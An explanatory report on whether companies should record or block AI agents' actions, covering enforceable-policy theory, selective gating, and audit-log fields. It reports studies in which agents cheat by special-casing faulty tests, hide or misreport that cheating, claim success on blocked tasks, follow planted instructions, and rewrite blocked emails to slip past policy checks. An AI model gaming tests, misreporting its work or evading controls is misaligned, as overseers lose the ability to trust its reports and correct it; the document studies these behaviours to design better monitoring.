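ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published an article arguing that being able to reconstruct what an AI system did doesn't mean a company controls it. In the article's example, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarize a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves some documents that the employee has no clearance to read. A good log would help an investigator explain how this happened. But nobody can undo the disclosure once the employee has read the summary, so *r* is close to zero and the only effective control is one that acts before the answer appears.

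I think the argument is even stronger for agents than for a single answer, because an agent can repeat a mistake faster than people read alerts. If the retailer's agent emails one customer file a minute and an employee opens the alert after an hour, 60 files have already been sent. The break-even rule understates this harm because it covers one action at a time, while in observe mode the harm includes everything the agent does until somebody intervenes.

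The article also describes constraining an action, an option between allowing and stopping it. The assistant could leave out the restricted documents and still write a summary from the rest. This lowers *C*, since the employee then loses some detail in a false alarm and not the whole answer. The article is an opinion piece without measurements. It acknowledges that a layer that intervenes too aggressively makes the system less useful and loses users' trust, that some checks can run afterwards, and that most companies can't yet interrupt their AI systems in this way.

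### Rules that a gateway cannot enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by blocking, however much harm a violation does. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far, not on future steps or on other runs that might have happened.

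His simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries one. The retailer could replace "file" with "customer database" to get a crude rule against leaks.

The rule is crude because it also stops emails that contain no customer data. The retailer wants to prevent customer information from flowing to outsiders, and Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals something about a customer depends on whether the agent would have written a different message had the customer's data been different, but the monitor can check only the message the agent wrote. It can enforce a stricter rule, though that rule may also forbid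 harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

A monitor also can't guarantee that a promise is kept. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, the monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still stop without delivering.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds a distinction between actions a monitor can control and actions it can only observe. Take a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse the logins, so the rule is enforceable. A rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units is not enforceable, because the monitor would have to stop time from passing. The retailer might have a rule requiring it to warn customers within 72 hours of a leak. A gateway can record that the retailer missed the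 deadline, but it has no tool call to refuse.

In their terms, observe mode treats every action as only observable. This creates a small design problem that Schneider's monitor avoids by halting at the first forbidden send. A recorder has to keep running after the violation. If it stays in the "file read" state, it logs every later email as another violation, but if it resets, it may miss a second leak.

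Basin and colleagues also require an enforcement monitor to stop every run that breaks the policy (soundness) and no run that complies (transparency). The gateway in the illustration above fails both requirements because it misses 5 of 100 violations and flags 3,996 legitimate actions. Their theory describes what a monitor could enforce if it always judged the steps correctly, while the break-even rule applies when it sometimes misjudges them, as is usual.

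### The case for recording first

Security staff usually count the damage from access they should have refused, but the damage from refusing access that somebody needed is less visible. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of a user who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline. Somebody has changed the printer's configuration, and the administrator can't be found. The access rules forbid the user to edit the configuration. They are sensible on most days, but here they make the user miss the deadline.

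Blocking an action can do far more damage in a hospital. *Adapting usage control as a deterrent* notes that systems have sometimes denied access to people who could have prevented a calamity. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare overly tight access rules to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. When *C* is this large, the break-even rule favors letting a doubtful action through even if *H* is also large.

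Povey's optimistic access control divides actions into three groups. The system allows legitimate actions and blocks dangerous ones, as usual. The third group is questionable actions, which need more privileges than the user normally has but may well be justified. The system allows these too, but logs them and lets an administrator reverse them later. This approach assumes that users are mostly trustworthy, that questionable actions are rare, and that the administrator can repair any damage.

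Povey's conditions for a questionable action are much stricter than those of observe mode. The system may run a procedure only if somebody has certified a way to reverse its effects, and it must write everything needed for the reversal to an append-only log. An ordinary observe-mode log contains a verdict and perhaps the tool's inputs, which is often too little to reverse the action. Povey also thought his approach suited collaborative and urgent work such as health care better than accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

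The assumption that users are trustworthy is doubtful for agents. An employee who edits the printer configuration presumably wants to print something, but an agent that follows instructions planted in a complaint may be working for whoever planted them, and it can take questionable actions all day. Povey's administrator could also talk to or punish a user who had gone too far. The retailer can take tools away from an agent or hold the employee who runs it responsible, but neither is quite the same as talking to or punishing a user.

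Etalle and Winsborough's *A posteriori compliance control* (2007) relies more openly on deterrence. Only people who work on auditable systems and face penalties for violations receive the data, and logs are then used to verify that their actions were authorized. One reason for this approach is that preventive controls often stop working once data moves to another system. The retailer's gateway can control whether the delivery contractor gets a customer list, but it can't stop the contractor from copying the list afterwards. A contract with audits and penalties might. Etalle and Winsborough describe their approach as complementary to prevention.

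Another advantage of checking afterwards is that the check can wait for more evidence. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a method for checking privacy policies against incomplete logs. The method checks as much of a policy as the current log allows, then checks the rest when the log has grown. For example, a rule that customers must be warned within 72 hours could stay open until the warning was sent or the deadline passed. The method can express real privacy laws, including HIPAA, the US law on health data, but the paper left testing it on such laws for later.

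A company that blocks an agent's actions still needs good records. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), tools that block actions at runtime don't typically let anyone verify compliance afterwards from recorded evidence. If a customer asks whether the retailer ever sent her data outside the company, a list of blocked emails is of little use, because she is asking about the emails that were sent.

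### Blocking some actions and recording the rest

Since *r* varies so much between actions, choosing one mode for everything an agent does makes little sense. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by their consequences and by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email for a person to check is fully reversible, and writing case notes is reversible. Blocking a card, or making a trade that the bank can still cancel, is partially reversible. Moving funds and filing a report with a regulator are irreversible, and the filing also has legal effect. Creating further agents doesn't really fit on this scale. The paper calls it "amplifying", because the harm depends on what the new agents do.

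*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the system's state before any destructive action, so that an operator can undo the action if every other defense fails. Rollback works only for things the company controls. For irreversible actions outside that control, such as sending emails and calling other companies' services, *Parallax* recommends human approval.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to the same doubt differently depending on whether the next action can be reversed. In its example, an agent prepares an application for property insurance. The documents contain three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, but the agent's summary mentions "one material issue". If the next step is an internal check that the insurer can reverse, the system lets it proceed and monitors it. If the next step is to bind the insurance, which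 commits the insurer, the system sends the case to a reviewer. An engineer, not the agent, decides in advance which actions are reversible.

They also deal with approvals that have gone out of date. Suppose an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the system cancels it and holds the payment for a senior reviewer. In a scripted test with 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the test shows how the mechanism works but little about how it would compare with a serious alternative.

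Waghmare and Sufi have better evidence on the drawbacks of selective blocking. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two existing benchmarks and calculated when different gates would have required approval. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| When the gate asks for approval | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
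|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility class, and for outgoing calls after the agent has read data | 29 | 1,904 |

Asking only about severe actions required over 40% fewer requests than asking about every write, but it missed 20 of the 29 attacks. The gate in the last row, which works much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading, caught 11 more attacks than the gate on writes, with only nine more requests. Catching those 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leave, since an agent can put data into the address it requests.

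The last gate would still have interrupted the harmless runs about 1.6 times each, and only 119 of them both succeeded and needed no approval. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. To reduce interruptions, a real company would probably have to rely mostly on listing the destinations it trusts. The gate doesn't treat an outgoing call as suspicious if every destination is on that list, which was empty in the replay.

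The retailer could also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. It could record its agent's internal notes without delaying them, but hold each email to an unlisted outside address for 15 minutes before sending it. An employee who reads the alert in that time can cancel the email and keep the 40 records inside the company. Emails that nobody cancels still go out, so the contractor would get the delivery file 15 minutes late.

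## Do agents behave differently when they are recorded or blocked?

A company that uses observe mode to predict the effects of blocking assumes that its agent attempts the same actions in both modes. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this assumption in February 2026 with the GAP benchmark. They set up agents in six regulated fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), each with four or five mock tools that returned invented data with planted personal details. In each field, they used seven scenarios designed to lead the agent into a forbidden call, for example with a false emergency or a direct request, and two with legitimate requests.

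They ran every scenario on six models in all three modes (unmonitored, observe and enforce), with three versions of the instructions and two wordings of the request. They repeated each combination three times, and 17,420 of the 17,496 runs gave usable results. A run counted as a violation if the agent attempted at least one forbidden call, even if enforcement blocked it, so violations can be compared across modes.

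With neutral instructions, which neither warned about safety nor pushed the agent to use its tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden call in 20% of the hostile runs. The other five models did so in 67% to 79%. The mode made little difference to the attempts:

| Compared with unmonitored runs | Result under neutral instructions |
|---|---|
| Forbidden attempts in observe mode | No detectable difference; largest gap in any model 2.7 percentage points |
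| Forbidden attempts in enforce mode | No detectable difference; largest gap in any model 4.5 points |
| Leaks of personal data in enforce mode | 6 to 31 points lower, depending on the model |

A leak here means that the agent attempted a forbidden call and planted personal data appeared in its reply.

### What the benchmark could detect

The agents had no way to notice the recording, so any difference between observed and unmonitored runs had to be chance. The 2.7-point result confirms that the recorder did not disturb the agents, but it does not show how an agent would behave if it knew about the recording.

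The enforcement result is weaker evidence than it looks because each model had only about 252 hostile runs per mode. With samples that size, a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance. Cartagena and Teixeira calculate that they could reliably detect only effects of at least 10 to 13 points, so they would probably have missed a drop in a model's attempts from 77% to 70%.

The measure is also a problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. An agent in enforce mode learns about the blocking when it attempts a forbidden call and the system denies it. That attempt already makes the run count as a violation, whether the agent then gives up or tries ten more times. The only earlier sign is that enforcement also removes personal data from the output of permitted tools, which an agent might notice. The benchmark was therefore very unlikely to find a deterrent effect. It shows that blocking does not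 prevent the first attempt, as you would expect when nothing warns the agent beforehand.

Cartagena and Teixeira leave the study of how agents react to a denial to future work. In their preliminary observations, some models stop, others keep trying, and in extreme cases a model reports success on a task that enforcement had blocked.

All the agents, including the unmonitored ones, were also told in their instructions that the system might deny a tool call. This may have contributed to what happened in one run, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that a prompt was trying to manipulate it but still requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls could decide whether to grant them. The requests failed because the run was in enforce mode. In observe mode, the gateway would not block such requests, even if the agent was relying on it to do so.

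### Leaks and false alarms

Enforcement reduced leaks but did not end them. GLM-4.7, which had the largest reduction, leaked in 57% of its neutral runs across all three modes. If observed runs leaked as often as unmonitored ones, its leak rate was about 67% without enforcement and 36% with it. Leaks may have continued under enforcement because the mock tools returned all their data whatever the agent asked for. A permitted call could therefore return personal details, and the filter removed only those that matched its patterns.

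The scoring rules flagged 147 of the 3,887 legitimate runs, or 3.8%, close to the 4% in the break-even example. But DeepSeek V3.2 caused 92 of the 147 flags and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused none. The false-alarm rate was 1.8% with neutral instructions and 7.7% with instructions that encouraged tool use. A rule's false-alarm rate may therefore change when a company changes the model or the prompt.

Some of these flags were arguably correct. In one scenario, the user made a legitimate request to check a single logging setting. DeepSeek V3.2 found the setting and then requested the whole configuration, which broke the rule against exposing secrets.

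Newer versions have replaced all six models. The tasks were short, with one user message and at most ten turns. Edictum, the policy library behind the benchmark, is in the same online account as the benchmark's code and appears to be Cartagena's own. The same rules both blocked and scored calls, so a harmful call they missed would have counted as safe in every mode.

### Telling the agent about the record

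The instructions changed behavior far more than the choice between recording and blocking did. Adding a paragraph of instructions to verify authorization before calling any tool cut GPT-5.2's forbidden attempts from 69% to 27%. A sentence about recording in the instructions might also change behavior.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the effect of telling an agent that it is being recorded. In each coding task, one of the visible tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, usually by writing a special case for that test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without the warning, and on 6 of the same 60 when the instructions included "This session is recorded." A repeat of the experiment gave 24 and 6. The warning did not measurably hurt honest work, since the model solved 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with or without it.

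Ghosh's results with other sentences make it doubtful that the model was responding to the risk of detection. The model still cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 times when told that a person would review the work. It cheated only once when given a plain instruction not to special-case tests, which mentioned no observer. Ghosh also gave some agents a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. They cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, but never through that tool. Perhaps the mention of recording mainly reminds the model of a rule it already has, but Ghosh's data can't distinguish this from an expectation of being caught.

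The notice probably has to come before the task starts. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined for timing, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. Others need to replicate the result, because only Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated often enough to measure deterrence and the record came from Ghosh's own logging tool.

A similar experiment on other models gave mixed results. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, told half of their coding agents that every file change was logged and that a human auditor would review it. Each model had 60 runs with the sentence and 60 without:

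| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 38 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 41 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ozer and Nti registered a test on five of these models in advance. The sentence lowered the odds of cheating by about 40%, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash later, and the model-by-model comparisons are exploratory. The large drop for Kimi K3 is therefore worth testing again before anyone relies on the notice.

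Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study, but it cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks. The two studies used different tasks, and Ozer and Nti forbade changes to the test file, while Ghosh allowed them. A model's response to a notice in one setup evidently does not reliably predict its response in another.

A clearer rule worked better than a notice in this study as well. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification takes priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across all seven models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, on which the auditor notice had no effect. This suggests that the retailer should put its rule on customer records in the agent's instructions, along with what to do when no approval exists.

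There is weaker evidence that telling models they are being monitored affects how they write. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents. The agents' vocabulary became about 24% more varied over a debate when they were told that observers were monitoring and evaluating them, and about 18% more varied when they were told that researchers were only the audience. But a change in vocabulary is very weak evidence about what an agent will do, such as whether it will email a customer list.

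### Notices that backfire

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents in teams with a shared chat and forbade them to discuss their tasks. Half of the teams read that a human auditor reviewed the logged chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents broke the rule, compared with 3.2% in the others. Most of the 68 forbidden posts pointed out that a test was faulty, and 12 addressed "the team lead". The agents seem to have treated the log as a way to reach a person. Although these posts broke the rule, a company might be glad to receive many of them.

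Cheating on the tasks themselves was 3 to 8 points lower in the monitored teams, but this comparison was exploratory, and the notice concerned the chat, not the code. The notice did not reliably make agents more willing to report a teammate who had admitted to cheating (31% against 29%).

Telling a model that enforcement is weak can make it less likely to follow a rule than not mentioning enforcement at all. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models by having them recommend a supplier under a rule that large purchases must come from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning penalties, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. Gemma 4 31B's compliance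 fell from 100% to 48%, while five of the twelve models stayed at 100%.

The fine equaled the saving, so an agent that weighed one against the other would break the rule unless an audit was certain. The added text introduced the fine and the low chance of an audit together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

No agent in these experiments was told that it was in observe mode. Okamoto and colleagues' weak audit is the closest match, and it suggests that telling an agent could be a bad idea. An agent might find out anyway, for example from the environment variable that AI Agent Assembly sets. If the retailer wants a notice, it could state the rule and mention the record without describing what the gateway does with a violation. The retailer should keep the same notice when blocking starts. Otherwise the notice and the gateway's response to violations would change at once, and the counts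 from the trial may not predict how many calls the gateway will block.

### What agents write about their actions

An agent's own account is not a substitute for the record, even when the agent knows it is being recorded. Cartagena and Teixeira found the widest gap between words and actions in GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged tool use. It refused 266 requests in its final reply, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same instructions was 7%. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply masked personal details that the tool call contained in full.

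Some of these refusals may be less contradictory than they sound. The benchmark scored only the final reply, so an agent could have fetched the data and then decided not to pass it on. That would follow a rule against disclosing customer data to the user but break a rule against accessing it. A reader needs to see the tool call to know which rule the agent broke.

Asking an agent for a report can get it to disclose cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the agents admitted the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

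Ozer and Nti's agents also submitted reports, but were much less candid than Ghosh's. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the conflict in 97% of the 467 cheating runs, but only 142 reports (30%) clearly explained it. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cheating runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Ghosh's more direct question may account for part of the difference between the studies, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash differed under the same instructions.

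The finished work doesn't always show everything the agent did, either. In three of Ghosh's runs, the call log contained an edit to the tests that did not appear in the final files.

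## What should the record say about the policy and the attempted action?

An entry about the email with 40 customer records is useful only if somebody who knows nothing about the case can work out from it whether the agent broke a rule. In *Auditable Agents*, the result of such an audit has the form

*V* = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ),

and each of the five parts depends on a different property of the record:

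| Part of the result | Property of the record | For the retailer's email |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | The agent asked the email tool to send 40 customer records to an outside address |
| *c*, the context | Lifecycle coverage | This was its first attempt, during work on a complaint |
| ν, complied or violated | Policy checkability | Violated, because the rule required an approval and none existed |
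| *r*, who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | The agent, working for the support team |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | A later change to the entry would be detectable |

The auditor's ν differs slightly from the gateway's verdict. The gateway determines before the action what the policy requires, and the auditor judges afterwards whether the action met that requirement. When the gateway's verdict on an email is "require approval", the auditor's judgment is "complied" if a manager approved the email and "violated" if it was sent without approval.

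A log can list every action and still lack most of the information an auditor needs. The paper distinguishes the share of relevant actions that appear in the log from the share of needed fields kept for each action. If the retailer's log has an entry for each of the 1,000 emails, but each entry contains only two of the five fields an auditor needs, the first measure is 100% and the second is 40%.

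Missing context can be hard to notice. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary approved message from an attempt to get around the policy. Without a "blocked" entry, the auditor also can't tell whether the email was never blocked or the block wasn't recorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper treats it as an open problem and leaves a complete audit of a deployed system to future work.

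### One missing field

The rule on customer records needs three facts: whether the address is outside the company, whether the email contains customer records, and whether a person approved it. *Auditable Agents* includes a proposition about what happens when one of these is missing. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let *L* be the record. If some field in *F* is absent from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

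π(*L*) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means undecidable. The proof is short because the paper defines a rule as decidable only if the record contains all the fields the rule needs.

Without the approval field, the retailer's log wouldn't show whether a manager had approved an email, so the retailer couldn't use it to check the approval rule. Logging more emails in the same format wouldn't help. If three of the retailer's 20 rules involved approvals, the share of rules it could check would fall from 100% to 85%. It also couldn't repair the old entries unless the approvals had left a trace elsewhere, such as a support ticket containing the email's identifier.

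"Approval: none found" means that the gateway looked for an approval and found none, so the email broke the rule. If the approval field is missing, the email may or may not have broken it. Software that fills gaps with default values makes these two cases impossible to tell apart. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft standard for its toolkit for governing agents, makes an action's outcome optional in one of its entry formats and sets it to "success" by default. The approver, the policy version and the matched rule are also optional, so an entry can follow the specification without showing whether the retailer's rule was broken.

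The proposition is stricter than necessary in one respect. An email to a colleague complies with the retailer's rule whatever the approval field would have contained, so a checker could clear most emails without that field. Only the few emails that took customer records outside the company remain undecidable, but those are the ones an investigator cares about. The proposition also covers too little, because it applies only when a field is missing from every relevant entry. If one email's entry has the approval field and another's lacks it, the second email is still undecidable. The retailer should therefore test whether each entry has the necessary fields, not just whether the log's format includes them.

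All of this concerns rules that a machine can check from recorded facts. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" requires judgment about meaning, and *Auditable Agents* leaves open how to check such rules.

Auditors often have to assess a claim about many actions at once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses the example of a firm claiming that all the emails with attachments its agent sent to outsiders in March complied with a particular policy. Such a claim is auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records needed and who writes them, and how to decide whether the claim is true. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. One proven violation makes the claim about March false. If the firm has 60 such emails and can show the required approvals for 58, but the approval records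 for the other two are missing, the claim is undecidable and the audit has to name the missing records. If one of those two emails turns out to have had no approval, the claim is false, and the last missing record no longer affects the result.

### The policy fields

The record should identify the policy by its name, its version and a digest of its text. A digest is a short string computed from the text. It changes if any character of the text changes, so a reader can detect an edit even if nobody updated the version number.

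The component that checks the action should fill in these fields, because different machines can apply different versions of the policy at the same time. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* describes Lumen, a product that checks how employees and coding agents use AI tools on company computers. An administrator can edit a Lumen policy in place, and each computer picks up the new version at its next check-in. If the central console added the version number to incoming entries, some entries would show a version that the computer had not yet received.

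The next field is the rule that produced the verdict. Tallam includes every policy clause involved in the decision, since several can apply at once. The field also needs a value for cases where no rule matched and a default determined the verdict. Otherwise a reader can't tell a default denial from an entry whose rule was lost.

The inputs are the values the rule used, with their sources. For the email, the recipient's domain comes from the tool call, the kind of data comes from a classifier that may be wrong, and the approval comes from the retailer's approval system. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the policy engine also receives the origin of the instruction, meaning whether it came from the person in charge or from content the agent retrieved. Knowing the origin would be very helpful if somebody planted the instruction in the complaint, but it can be hard to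 establish, so the field should allow "undetermined".

If a person approved the action, the record should include the approver's name, the time, and the approval prompt that the person saw, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does. The prompt matters because a manager who clicked "yes" on "Send the delivery file?" approved something different from one who clicked "yes" after seeing a list of 40 names.

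### Separate fields for verdict, mode and response

Lumen stores the mode and the policy's intended response in two fields, "action.mode" and "action.intended". If a computer is in monitoring mode and its policy contains a blocking rule, the finding has the mode "monitor" and the intended response "block". The console can show how many interactions the policy would have blocked in the past 24 hours. Under Lumen's default policy, this number is always zero because every rule only logs.

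The record should take the mode from the component that handled the action. For example, up to version 2.10.0, switching a computer to monitoring affected only the main background program. Four other components, including the one that checks Claude Code, kept blocking and redacting, and wrote "enforce" in their entries. Those entries were correct, even though they contradicted the console. If the mode had come from the console, the entries would have listed "monitor" as the mode for a prompt that was blocked.

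Even the correct mode doesn't prove what happened to a particular action, so the record needs a third field for the gateway's response. For the retailer's email, the three fields can combine like this:

| Verdict | Mode | What the gateway did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval | Observe | Forwarded the email | Normal for observe mode |
| Require approval | Enforce | Held the email | Normal for enforce mode |
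| Require approval | Enforce | Forwarded the email | Enforcement failed, or somebody overrode it |
| Allow | Enforce | Held the email | Another control or a fault stopped it |

The third row is the most serious, and a log with a single "decision" field would hide it. It is also useful to record the reason for the mode. For a few seconds after a restart, Lumen logs actions without blocking them, until the console sends the computer's mode. Without a recorded reason, a leak during those seconds would look as if an administrator had chosen log-only mode.

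### Replaying a verdict

Months later, an auditor may want to check that the gateway applied the policy correctly. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent's action may run, and it defines when a record is complete enough for this check. The record must contain enough information for the auditor to repeat the decision with identical inputs and get the same result, and to verify that nobody has changed the record or its place in the sequence. The auditor must be able to do both without relying on the agent's reasoning or on the systems that carried out the action.

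The decision is a function of three things,

*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*),

where *A* is the action in a standard form, *P* is the policy and *S* is the relevant state of the system, such as existing approvals or money already spent. Each record contains a sequence number, a digest of *A*, the version of *P*, a digest of *S*, the decision, the time and a digest of the previous record. Repeating the calculation doesn't send the email again or run the model again.

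An auditor can also replace *P* with another policy. In Fatmi's example, policy version 12 defers an email until a person approves it. A replay with the same inputs defers it again, while a replay under a stricter policy denies it. The retailer could use this to count the emails from last month that a new rule would have stopped.

Fatmi claims that replay needs no data beyond the record, but that is true only if someone has kept the original files. A digest can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If the retailer deletes its snapshot of the approval system, it still has proof that the snapshot existed but can no longer repeat the decision. Storing the input values in the record is often simpler. For the approval rule, three values are enough: outside address, customer records, and no approval found.

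Those values may not be enough to test a different rule. If the retailer wants to replay last month's emails against a rule about files with more than ten customer records, it needs the number of records in each file. The old rule didn't use that number, so a minimal log wouldn't contain it, and the retailer couldn't apply the new rule to that month's emails. Rerunning a classifier may also give a different answer if the vendor has updated it since the email went out, so the record should contain the classifier's original output and version.

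Fatmi's format also has no field for the mode, although Faramesh has a shadow mode. This matters for observe mode because an entry with the decision "deny" looks the same whether the system stopped the email or let it through. The mode might be part of the state *S*, but then the record contains only a digest of *S*. A reader also can't infer from "deny" that the system stopped the email, because the paper's principle that an action runs if and only if the decision is "permit" can't hold in shadow mode.

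### The action fields

The record should name the agent and its version, and the person or agent it acted for. If several agents were involved, it should show the whole chain of who acted for whom. In an example from *Auditable Agents*, one agent hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. A log that names only the second agent makes it look as if that agent acted on its own.

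Tallam's record contains the whole chain because the chain also determines what the agent may do. The agent may use only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. Suppose the retailer's support lead may read customer records and email customers, and passes a task to an agent that may email customers and contractors. For this task, the agent may only email customers. If the record named only the agent, an email to a contractor would look authorized.

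The record should next include the tool, its arguments and the target. Different requests can mean the same thing, so Fatmi converts them to a standard form with fields for the actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. In one of his examples, three email requests have the same standard form and digest despite differences in field order, an extra space and an empty extra field. The standard form makes it easier to count similar actions and apply a rule consistently, but it loses details. An extra space is harmless in an email but could change what a command does, so the record should also keep the original request or a protected copy of it.

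The agent's request may also differ from what the tool received, because a gateway can remove an access key or narrow a search before it forwards a call. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore has one field for the proposed action and another for the exact call that ran. In observe mode the two should be identical, so a difference would show that something had changed the call.

Other useful fields link the action to the rest of the agent's work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) contains a sample log entry that connects a tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the digital permit that authorized the call. An investigator could then look up which calls used a certain permit after the agent changed its plan.

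The attempted effect describes the action's consequence in ordinary words, such as "40 customer records reach an outside address." A reader can understand this without knowing how the email tool works. But the gateway has to infer the effect from the arguments and may miscount the records, so the description can't replace the arguments.

### From a proposal to a confirmed effect

An action passes through several stages, and different systems can observe each of them. A single status such as "success" doesn't show which stage the action reached.

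| Stage | What it means for the email | Who can attest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent wrote the tool call | The program that runs the model, or the gateway that received the call |
| Evaluated | The policy check reached a verdict | The policy engine |
| Sent | The gateway passed the call to the email tool | The gateway |
| Acknowledged | The tool replied that it had accepted the message | The tool; the gateway can attest only that it received the reply |
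| Confirmed | The recipient's server accepted the message | The retailer's mail server, which logs the other server's response |
| Reversed | Somebody undid the effect | The system where the effect occurred, after a new check |

The attempted effect is known once the action is proposed, but recording the realized effect requires a source from the "confirmed" row. Even then, the mail server can show that the message reached the other company's server, but not whether anybody opened it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends against using the word "verified" by itself. The record should name who checked the result, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent and when they stopped checking.

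The word "reversed" needs the same care. If the retailer asks the recipient to delete the file, the record can state that the retailer asked at 11:15 and the recipient replied at 11:40, but not that the disclosure was reversed, since copies may remain. If a database entry was changed, a new query can confirm that the old value is back.

An action may not leave evidence of every stage. For example, the email tool could send the message and crash before replying. The record would then have a "sent" entry and a confirmation from the mail server, but no acknowledgment from the tool. Without the mail server's log, the correct status would be "unknown". A rule that automatically treats missing acknowledgments as failures would wrongly mark this action as failed.

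### Retries, partial success and scripts

When the tool crashes like this, the agent sees an error and will probably try again. The gateway then receives two attempts with the same content, and the outsider may have two copies of the file. Each attempt needs its own identifier, and a retry also needs a link to the attempt it repeats. Some tools accept an idempotency token, a unique code that the caller reuses on a retry so the tool performs the job only once. Recording the token helps an investigator tell a harmless repeat from a second email.

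Fatmi uses the digest of the standard form to recognize duplicates. In a test with a million identical requests, handled by 64 processes at once, the system never ran the action twice. This prevents accidental double payments, but intentional repeats can look like duplicates too. If the retailer's agent sends the same reminder to the same customer every Monday, the reminders may all have the same digest because it identifies only their content. Fatmi lets a policy declare that an action may repeat, but the log still needs a separate identifier for each Monday's reminder.

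The digest also doesn't link a blocked email to its rewritten version, because the content has changed. The program that runs the agent may be able to supply that link. If it can't, the record should at least show that both attempts belong to the same task, so a reader can compare them.

When an action partly succeeds, the record should give the result for each target. Suppose the agent sends the 40 records to three outside addresses, and two servers accept the message while one rejects it. The attempted effect is a disclosure to three recipients, and the realized effect is a disclosure to two. A single result of "success" or "failure" would either overstate the disclosure or hide it. An employee who has to ask the recipients to delete the records also needs to know which two received them.

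A script is the hardest case. Instead of calling the email tool 40 times, a coding agent could write a short program that reads the customer database and sends 40 emails, then run it with one tool call. The gateway receives one request, "run this program", and returns one verdict. No general method can work out in advance everything an arbitrary program will do, so the record may have to list the attempted effect as "undetermined".

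The retailer would need a second interception point near the effects, for example at the mail server. Each of the 40 emails could then have its own entry, with its own verdict and a link to the script's entry. Tallam's format includes identifiers for linking parent and child actions. If no such entries exist, the script's entry should make clear that nobody counted its effects. Otherwise a monthly report would count 40 disclosures as one action.

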